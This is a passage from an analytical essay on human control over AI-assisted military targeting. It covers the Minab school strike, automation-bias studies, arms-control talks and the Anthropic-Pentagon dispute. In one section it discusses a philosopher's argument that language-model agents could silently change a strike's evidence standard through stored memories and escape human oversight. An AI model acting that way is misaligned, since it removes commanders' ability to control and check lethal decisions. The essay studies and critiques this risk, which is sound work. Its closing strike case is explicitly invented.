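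The building had once belonged to that compound. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), in which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried reporting by The Washington Post, describes satellite images showing that by 2016 the building stood behind a wall and had its own entrances. But The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled it as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of the same investigation, officers there used the outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike.

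At least one person had noticed the mistake. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes at the site in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting that The Decoder summarised. Others later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the building had stayed on the list for years and what procedure an analyst with doubts is supposed to follow.

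*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) explains that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. In Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, anonymous sources who spoke to CNN make the most important claim about the approval, that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

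AI's part in the strike is much less clear. US forces planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, which suggested targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. Maven runs partly on Claude, Anthropic's large language model. After a strike, the combined system can also review the damage and produce a new list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. This shows that the software helped to run the campaign, but not that it put the school on the list. The United States had been compiling Iranian targets for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Post that he would be surprised if the site was not already among them. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that Claude does not directly create targets. Other media reports cite over-reliance on AI, as O'Connor notes,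 but the evidence for old data and ignored warnings is much stronger.

The speed AI made possible may have contributed indirectly. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and three people familiar with the vetting process told The Post that older targets may not have been rechecked. US forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, or more than 400 a day. An army that uses software to propose targets faster also needs more people to check them. Zhang (2026) reported in July, in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had instead shrunk from ten people to one.

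Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said less than two weeks after the strike that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing made public about Minab contradicts him. If CNN's sources are right, the software displayed a correct warning, and commanders with the authority to act on it overruled it. They were not deferring to a machine, and they had more agency than the officers who worked from their list. The government has not said who approved the strike on the school itself. Such approvals usually come from a three-star commander, who may have seen an entry that looked valid and no sign that anyone had doubted it.

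### What experiments show about trust in machines

Unlike reporters, psychologists can put volunteers through the same decision under different conditions. They use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement or contrary evidence. It leads people to miss things the machine does not flag and to follow its recommendations when they are wrong.

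In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch the gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges plainly showed, students with the aid noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn extended this research to a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and a chance to change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described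 the adviser as highly competent, so the study does not support the idea that people simply obey computers. It suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator perform worse, by giving her confidence in the software without teaching her where it fails.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill in two experiments, also published in 2024, with more than 500 participants in all. The participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. The robot disagreed at random, and the participants' accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

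An operator is sometimes right to change her mind when a program disagrees with her. Suppose she is right 70 per cent of the time and the program 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, she alone will be right in seven and the program alone in 27. The program is therefore right in about four out of five disagreements, and she should usually defer to it. If the program is no better than chance, she will be right in 70 per cent of their disagreements and should keep to her own view. Holbrook's participants went wrong because they trusted worthless advice. To avoid their mistake, an officer has to know how reliable her software is in the conditions she faces, which she cannot learn from a figure based on the manufacturer's own tests.

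Trained professionals can also be misled by a machine's advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six medical cases to diagnose with help from a language model. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, though they were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training helped.

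Other studies found too little trust. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the American war colleges and reported in 2023 that many were hesitant to trust AI-enhanced weapons, while some supported weapons they did not trust. The survey is valuable because the respondents were serving officers, but their opinions of an imagined weapon are poor evidence of what they would do after hundreds of alerts on a night shift. Someone who distrusts a program at first can stop checking it after a month without errors.

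Distrust doesn't make an officer a good check either. An officer who rejects suggestions without being able to tell good from bad will discard accurate ones. The captain of the Vincennes did not act on accurate data from his own ship's computers. The experiments also leave out much of what could matter in war. No lives were at stake, the participants had no comrades to protect, and the researchers planted errors far more often than a well-tested system would make them. Frequent errors may keep people alert, so a reviewer may be less likely than these participants to catch a mistake if the program is wrong only once in 500 suggestions.

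### Software that chooses what to investigate

In most of these experiments, the machine gives an answer and the person can look at the same picture, but that setup may soon be out of date. In BABL AI's April 2026 paper on AI agents, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that agents built on language models can make the approving officer's judgement almost irrelevant. Her main concern is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports into one account of what is happening.

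Suppose a commander types that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. An older system could do little with this request unless engineers had prepared for it. An agent can work out that it should look for the hostage's clothes, find a patch of blue in the pictures from three cameras, send a drone for a closer view and give a probable answer. Davidovic attributes this to the agent's initiative, its ability to interpret evidence, its ability to break a goal into smaller ones and change their order, and a memory that it updates and uses in later cases.

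She thinks the same features move authority away from people. For instance, an agent may have stored a record that tree shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, and so accept a weaker match the next time. This changes the standard of evidence for a strike without human approval. An officer who sees only that the agent has identified a vehicle will not know about the change, and may be unable to tell whether a surprising result is a mistake or reflects stored information the officer lacks.

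Her argument depends on a modest minimum for human judgement, that it should be among the first things we would mention in explaining why a strike happened and what justified it. Data fusion and analysis usually explain why an army hit one target and not another. If agents do that work, she reasons, human judgement no longer meets the minimum, whoever gives the final approval. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. She also says it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted these agents, and that there is no public evidence that Lattice, her main example of a battle-management system, has a language model at its centre.

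A defender of the agents could say that people exercise judgement when they build and test them. Davidovic agrees that nobody has to decide at every step. But an agent that revises its goals and draws on new memories may do something that neither its developers nor the commander intended, and then their intentions do not explain the result. That is a good reply if the agent can revise anything. But engineers could restrict what it can revise, for example by setting the standard of evidence in ordinary code that the language model cannot reinterpret, and Davidovic recommends such safeguards.

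She takes more seriously the suggestion that people could supervise an agent while it works. She thinks they could not keep up with so many small choices unless they used another AI system to watch the first, and they would then be judging the second system's reports. Her objection holds for watching every choice, but inspectors can usually find out whether a process is working by checking a sample. If a team picked 30 of the day's 1,000 suggestions at random and rebuilt each case from the original video and messages, it could find a common fault, though it would probably miss a rare one.

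The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused was near a murder and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor writes and submits the charges against an innocent man, but the officer's omission explains why she does so.

The comparison works well for an officer who has only the agent's summary. If the agent discards footage of children arriving at a house, she cannot find them in what remains, however careful she is. But the comparison could equally describe a general in 1944 whose intelligence staff chose which photographs to show him. Davidovic's point must be that the general's staff were people, so human judgement still explained the choice of target, even if that judgement was not the general's. Her argument is therefore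 strongest against an army that replaces all of those analysts, and weaker where some of them still work from the original evidence.

The result of her test of explanation can also depend on the question we ask. If we ask why a missile hit this house and not the one next door, the agent's selection may be most of the answer. But to explain why the army was prepared to hit any house on such thin evidence, we would want to know who allowed the checks to be skipped. The Minab reports show how natural the second question is. Even when an agent chooses the targets, people decide what it may do without them, and that decision can explain a great deal.

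An army could measure whether an approval has any effect. Suppose an agent suggests 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and an officer with separate, up-to-date images rejects seven of the wrong ones and five of the right ones. The share of attacks that are mistaken falls from 10 per cent to 3 out of 88, or about 3 per cent, so her judgement clearly matters. If she sees only the agent's summary and approves all 100, Davidovic is right that her judgement is empty. The conclusion that agents and human judgement are incompatible is therefore too general, but Davidovic's warning about approval based on the agent's own account is sound. Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and advises governments to rely less heavily on human involvement and put more effort into testing. Armies that follow this advice should keep the human reviewers who are still catching errors.

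### When approval is a decision

The most important factor in these cases is whether the person approving a strike has independent information about the target. The officers who used Lavender could reportedly have refused any name, and the commanders who approved targets in Iran could have removed any building from the list. But the officers had almost nothing to check the score against, and anyone who saw only the school's database entry had nothing to check its label against. A second source helps only if it could show that the first is wrong. Two programs that draw on the same outdated database will both label a school as a naval building. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, discusses reports that nobody checked the target data against current images, which would have shown a sports field and brightly painted walls.

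More time helps only if the officer can use it to get more information, which the Patriot crew in 2003 could not. Where fresh images exist, having time to open them can allow the officer to check the target instead of simply signing off on the strike. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence are "exceedingly small", and blamed leaders for confusing speed and scale with victory. Commanders can lengthen those windows by striking fewer targets or assigning more reviewers, though this brings some military disadvantage if the targets are missile launchers about to fire.

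The evidence for training is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn's results favour deep knowledge over a brief introduction, but the Pakistani doctors made more mistakes with bad advice despite 20 hours of training. Practice with software that sometimes fails seems more promising than lectures on bias, because operators learn what failure looks like. An army could continue this practice during operations by adding known false targets to the queue, with a safeguard to prevent attacks on them. An officer who approves every real target on her list may have been given a good list, but if she also approves four out of five planted errors, her commander will know that her approval is weak evidence that a target is valid.

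People can refuse a strike only if someone listens to their objections. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 was right but had no effect on the strike. Officers may also hesitate to object if unwelcome findings end careers. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump's claim. According to Cohen, this angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. The effect on others is hard to prove, but an officer deciding whether to hold up a target list in the first days of a war would have had reason to remember what happened to the director.

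People who approve strikes also need to learn whether they were right. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. After Minab, analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which they examine all the relevant intelligence. One US official told CNN that the Pentagon's own investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command had restricted information from that investigation to a handful of officers, CNN's sources said, while other commanders were still approving strikes on Iran.

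## Who sets the terms of human control: states, campaigners and companies

Officials, executives and engineers, not the officers who approved strikes on Iran, chose the officers' software, the number of analysts who checked its data, and the limits within which the officers worked. Diplomats in Geneva have spent years arguing about which limits every army should accept. These people help to cause deaths, mostly without knowing who will die. Much of the diplomats' argument has been about the phrase "meaningful human control".

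### Meaningful human control and its tests

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control, and the group wanted to know what would stop that control from being nominal. Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Heather Roff later developed the idea from two judgements they expected most people to share. One is that no machine should use force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, does not have enough control. They concluded that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, that its users must have accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings and be able to act in time, and that somebody must be accountable.

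The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target would fail this test, even though they approved every name. But the test does not specify how reliable a weapon must be or how much its user must know, so two governments could both accept it and still run their armies very differently.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, gave a more exact account of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), based on two conditions they call tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander sends a munition to destroy a radar, but would not want it to attack if a school bus were parked alongside. The munition tracks her reasons if it can detect the bus and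 hold off. A munition that reacts only to the radar's signal fails the condition, even if it works exactly as its engineers intended.

The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the munition hits the bus. Its engineer knew that it could not detect buses but believed the army would use it only at sea, while the commander knew there were buses in the town but believed the munition would avoid them. The condition is not met, because neither person understood both the munition's limits and where it would be used.

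Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon, so a well-designed weapon that nobody supervised might satisfy both. An operator could also approve every attack and still lack meaningful control. This is a strength of the account, because it considers the role of engineers and procurement offices. But it leaves open the hard question of who decides whose reasons the weapon should follow when the commander, her government and the people of the town have different ones.

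### The American alternative

The US Department of Defense's formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The requirement covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN experts, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of the same weapon. A sailor could not usefully approve each burst from a Phalanx, and a guided bomb that corrects its own course may carry out a commander's intention better than one a pilot has to steer.

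American officials also preferred "judgment" to "control" because, they pointed out, an operator who pressed the button by reflex whenever the system recommended a strike could control every part of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment. Almost the same worry led Article 36 to add the word "meaningful". Both sides think reflexive approval is worthless, but they disagree about who should decide when an approval is more than a reflex.

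Under the directive, the department reviews its own autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most of them before development begins and again before troops receive them, looking for evidence of realistic testing and adequate training. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. These reviews place real obligations on named officials long before any strike. But the directive contains no standard that an outsider could use to show that an officer exercised too little judgement. As Bode and Huelss would expect, what crews already do is likely to become the measure of what is appropriate.

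### A phrase that can justify weapons

Anna-Katharina Ferl, a political scientist, argues in *Imagining Meaningful Human Control* (2024) that the phrase "meaningful human control" contains competing visions of future war, and that people use it to make autonomous weapons acceptable as well as to condemn them. A campaigner who demands human control may want to prevent a war in which machines hunt people through a city. A defence ministry can use the same words to describe a clean, precise war in which professionals supervise excellent machines. Once the ministry has shown that its new weapon has a human supervisor, it can use the demand for human control to promote the weapon.

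Williams's question about which humans the phrase refers to adds to this suspicion. But the vagueness was useful, because governments that would have refused to discuss a ban agreed to discuss control. A ministry that claims to have control can also expect to be asked what that control consists of.

The proposed terms for human control have become less demanding over time, at least in their wording. In 2024 the UN experts' draft referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Article 36 (2024) treated this as equivalent to its own phrase and insisted that no state should permit a weapon or practice without it. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had changed the wording to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and by September 2026 delegates were discussing "control and human judgment". Campaigners noticed the change, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists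 an event held alongside the final session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### Campaigners and small states as agents

Human Security writers usually discuss civilians as people whom others protect. Humanitarian disarmament, a movement of campaign groups, survivors and sympathetic governments, gives some civilians a more active role. The movement tries to use law to prevent and repair the suffering weapons cause. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, describes its work in the autumn of 2026 on autonomous weapons in Geneva and cluster munitions in Laos.

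The movement's first great success was the ban on anti-personnel mines. In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, agreed only modest limits on landmines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, a leading champion of Human Security, then invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 states did so. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, was among those who accepted that year's Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign. Norway repeated the method after the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2006, and 94 states signed a ban in Oslo two years later. Survivors lobbied for that treaty too, and it obliges governments to help victims.

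Survivors in this movement have a political voice in a way that the villagers in a target database do not. They changed which weapons some armies could lawfully carry. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the bans still had effects in countries that had not joined. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them after orders fell and the weapons became hard to sell. The treaties have also proved vulnerable. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia decided to leave the mine ban.

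Smaller states have been persistent on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, records who spoke at the experts' session in March 2026. Five countries intervened ten times or more: Austria, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia and the United States. In September 2025, Brazil gathered 42 countries behind a joint statement that the draft was good enough to negotiate on, and a year later it gathered 47 behind an updated version. By then 76 states had endorsed that position, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members.

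### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their report in September 2026, but it disappointed many who had worked for it. According to the UN transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the result was still a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The decision lay with the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

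Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on its side halfway through the conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, presents them all as supporters, but Jurist describes them more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument, but the count of 98 is the better guide to the conference itself.

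At the September meeting, Russia had said that existing international law, including the law of war, fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for adding preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It also expected such weapons to bring humanitarian advantages. It called human control an important way of ensuring compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control.

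The United States was more positive about the experts' work and praised their progress on "the human element". It wanted to give them more time to clarify how existing law applies and to settle when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. It suggested specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice. At the conference, according to Jurist, it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Someone who accepts the American view that the law is adequate and the technology is changing quickly could reasonably think a treaty premature, but a government in no hurry to agree one could make the same argument every year.

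Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the attempt to open negotiations on a binding protocol. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed through the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account is consistent with what the conference's president told reporters. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two in the morning on Saturday it read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to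 "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone an hour and a half later.

The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he told AFP that the process should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it regulates. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the large arms producers whose opposition weakened the mandate.

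According to rumours among delegates, the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, that lack of instructions outweighed the wishes of 98 governments that night. Under this procedure, supporters of a treaty had political voice but little causal agency.

They could leave the convention, as the opponents of mines and cluster bombs did. Løvold thinks they will have to. The General Assembly decides by vote, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates that a large majority is available there. But South Africa, which wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, had warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention brings together states with different weapons and fears. An outside treaty would not bind an American or Russian officer. It might still affect that officer indirectly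 if a supplier's market for a banned weapon shrank, as Textron's did.

### What the draft asks of individuals

Most duties in the experts' text fall on states. The December 2025 version, for instance, would have barred them from acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Individuals appear mainly as people whom states must prepare and supervise.

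Two provisions of the July 2026 draft would matter most to an officer. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), one prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Somebody must therefore be able to foresee what the weapon will do. The other required human judgement and control, with practical guidance on how people should exercise them. An earlier version also called for measures to give users a "functional understanding" of their systems, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) as a key part of meaningful control.

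The agreed report still requires human judgement and control, and according to the group's chair it specifies how people exercise them. But Panama regretted the loss of operational guidance on applying them. France listed other omissions, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

The main difficulty is still when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation in which the chair asked whether the law always requires direct oversight while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Italy summarised the agreed text as allowing either direct or indirect control. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control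 at every phase and creates no new legal standard.

An officer might authorise a munition at six in the morning to search a square 20 kilometres wide for missile launchers until noon, and it might attack at ten to twelve. On Türkiye's reading, her decision at six may be all the control the text requires. But refugees may have entered the area at nine. If she could not have foreseen that, or limited how the munition would respond, the July draft's prohibition would seem to apply. The two provisions are in tension, and a future treaty would have to settle how long before an attack a person can authorise it and still count as having decided to kill.

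The text also has no legal force yet. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and Panama noted that its elements are not binding. For some years, the officer with the munition will find her own army's rules more important than the text.

### War as experiment

Long before she receives those rules, companies and engineers have made choices about her equipment. In *'Prototype warfare'* (2022), the political scientist Marijn Hoijtink studied how American military planners borrowed the software industry's methods. Traditionally, an army specifies a weapon, tests it and then issues it. In what Hoijtink calls an experimental way of warfare, the army fields unfinished systems, sees how they perform and keeps changing them, so combat becomes part of product development.

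In 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, openly invited foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian soldiers to try at the front and report back to the makers. The companies get evidence from combat that no test range can provide, while the soldiers get weapons and a chance to have faults corrected within weeks.

In such a system, an engineer can change a lethal decision without meeting anyone involved in it. For example, she may release an update that lowers the score at which a drone's software marks a shape as a vehicle. The next day, a pilot sees more marked shapes, some of which are hay carts. The pilot still chooses what to attack, but the engineer has changed his options, and the farmers with the carts have become part of a trial they never agreed to.

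Adapting weapons during a war is an old practice, and it saves lives. If nobody had altered Ukraine's drones to cope with jamming, many would have crashed, some of them into things they weren't meant to hit. Hoijtink's analysis is most troubling on what counts as success in an experiment. Customers complain when a drone misses, but often nobody notices when it hits the wrong target. A ministry could require checks for such mistakes when it signs the contract. The UNODA listing for an event by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms, describes procurement as the phase when officials specify how people and machines will interact.

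Engineers have sometimes tried to exercise their agency by refusing military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the American programme that later led to the Maven Smart System, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. The protest changed what the employees and Google did, but it had little effect on what the armed forces could buy.

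### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a larger confrontation that followed, Anthropic sought assurances that the US armed forces, which already used its Claude model, would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which keeps a supplier out of defence work.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. Anthropic's argument was about the competence of its models, and the company is best placed to know where they fail. It also had an ordinary commercial argument, that a firm may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe.

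The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its officials maintained that the law and the department's own policies already governed these uses, and that a private company must not dictate how the armed forces operate. The democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. A commander in the middle of a battle also cannot wait for a supplier to interpret its terms of service. Another supplier might impose worse restrictions, such as refusing to let its software help defend a country it disliked.

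The appeal to existing policy is weaker, because the department can rewrite or waive its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, whenever it likes. An assurance in a contract would have bound the department to an outside party, and both sides seem to have understood the dispute to be about that.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic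 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority gives weight to the maker's agency. A supplier that can alter how a model behaves after an army has started to depend on it has some power over what that army does, even if the supplier never objects to anything. The government could reduce its dependence by using several suppliers. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said included limits on the same two subjects.

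Anthropic's restriction would also have left out Claude's part in Maven, where an officer gives the final approval, because it concerned only weapons that attack without a person's decision. If Davidovic is right that AI agents can make such approval meaningless, a company may forbid only autonomous weapons and its AI may still supply most of the judgement behind a strike.

### Public opinion

Governments and campaigners both claim to speak for the public. In late 2020 Ipsos polled nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the campaign against autonomous weapons, asking how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Sixty-two per cent were opposed, 21 per cent were in favour and the rest were unsure. The question described weapons that choose and attack targets "without human intervention", but didn't mention an enemy or an alternative.

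In Michael Horowitz's 2016 experiment with American respondents, support for autonomous weapons rose when people read that other countries were developing them or that they would protect American troops. Many people evidently dislike the idea of a machine that kills, but dislike losing soldiers more. Their views put some pressure on ministers deciding whether to join a treaty, though they are unlikely to affect a contract for data-fusion software, which few voters will ever hear about.

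### Distant choices and the operator's approval

A choice about software or rules affects much more than any single approval does. One software threshold can affect every alert that thousands of officers see, and a ban on weapons that target people would remove a whole class of decisions. Decisions on the battlefield can still be important, because a distant choice doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of an officer's approval, and the influence of one often depends on the other.

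Suppose two armies each receive 1,000 suggested targets, of which 100 are wrong. The first army bought software that lets officers open recent images of each target. With it, careful officers would reject 60 of the wrong targets and hurried officers would reject ten. The second army bought a cheaper system that shows only a summary, with which careful officers would reject five and hurried officers two. Care would therefore prevent 50 mistaken attacks in the first army but only three in the second. The first army's software would prevent 55 more mistaken attacks than the cheaper system if officers were careful, but only eight more if they were hurried.

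People far away therefore decide how much the officer's judgement will be worth. A government that insists on human approval and then buys the second system removes most of the reason for having her. Her decisions can still matter when she has good information. Better engineering would not have prevented the Minab strike if, as CNN's sources said, commanders bypassed a correct warning.

Distance also limits what diplomats and engineers can know. In 2019, one analyst recorded that a naval building in Minab had become a school, a change that no treaty or contract could have recorded.

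## One strike examined with each framework

This case and its numbers are invented, though the case resembles the reported use of Lavender in Gaza. An army's software names 120 people as enemy fighters during a 12-hour shift, and it is wrong about 12 of them. An analyst checks each name before a drone attacks. She spends 20 seconds on each name, so she finishes in 40 minutes, but she catches only a quarter of the errors and nine wrong names pass. If she spent ten minutes on each name, she would catch three quarters of the errors and only three wrong names would pass, but the work would take 20 hours and the army would need a second analyst.

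One of the nine repairs mobile phones. The software flagged him because militants' phones had often been at his address. In 20 seconds the analyst can confirm only that he is a man, and the three errors she catches are all women. With ten minutes, she could have looked up the other phones at the address, found that hundreds of strangers' phones had been there too, and removed him from the list. She approves his name, and the drone destroys his home that night.

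### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

The slower check takes 19 hours and 20 minutes longer and keeps six more innocent people off the list, which is a little over three hours of extra work for each of them. The army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name without hiring anyone, because an analyst with no other duties could have given each one six minutes. Whoever set the staffing and the pace therefore helped decide whether the repairer lived, probably without ever hearing of him.

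Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, place responsibility in much the same way. They blame senior decisions about the organisation, rather than the operator's bias, when an army's procedures direct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They also doubt the reports that officers using Lavender had only seconds to decide, and think its use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted. Whether or not those reports are accurate, the officers worked within limits their superiors had set.

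The sum leaves out correct names that the analyst rejects. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of software that assesses teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted but objected to 10 per cent of the correct results. At those rates, an analyst would remove about five of the 12 wrong names and 11 of the 108 right ones, so most of the people she spared would be fighters. Commanders can review a rejected name the next day, but a fighter may kill someone in the meantime.

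Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The cadets followed wrong AI suggestions in 3.9 per cent of trials and rejected right ones in 44.4 per cent. The second figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted any unchanged answer as a rejection, and the 516 trials behind the figure roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include cadets who had agreed with the advice from the start. The low rate of following wrong advice is more encouraging. It may be partly because cadets had to study the aircraft and answer before they received the advice, whereas the analyst starts from the software's list.

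More time might also help less than the invented catch rates suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, time pressure did not make people adopt wrong AI advice more often, though it seemed to worsen the effect on their performance. Research on patent examiners, cited in Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), found a clearer effect. When examiners had less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The analyst's job is closer to theirs, because she too needs time to search for evidence that isn't in front of her.

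Naito's general rule is that reviewers can do their job only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the time available. Here, 120 names at ten minutes each require 1,200 minutes. One analyst has 720 minutes in a shift and two have 1,440. If the number of names grew by 30 per cent a year, two analysts would be enough for only about eight months. Naito is concerned with institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how many AI-written documents people send them, but an army can control its own list. A commander could limit it to 72 names a shift, giving one analyst ten minutes for each, and accept delays in attacking some fighters.

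### Six accounts of the repairer's death

Human Security scholars would start by asking who in the repairer's family and on his street is less safe now, and in what ways. Neighbours, for instance, may have lost the only place to get a phone mended, and may avoid anyone who owns several phones. Interviews and household surveys could show this. Residents who organise and demand an inquiry are agents in this account, but the analyst and her commander hardly appear in it.

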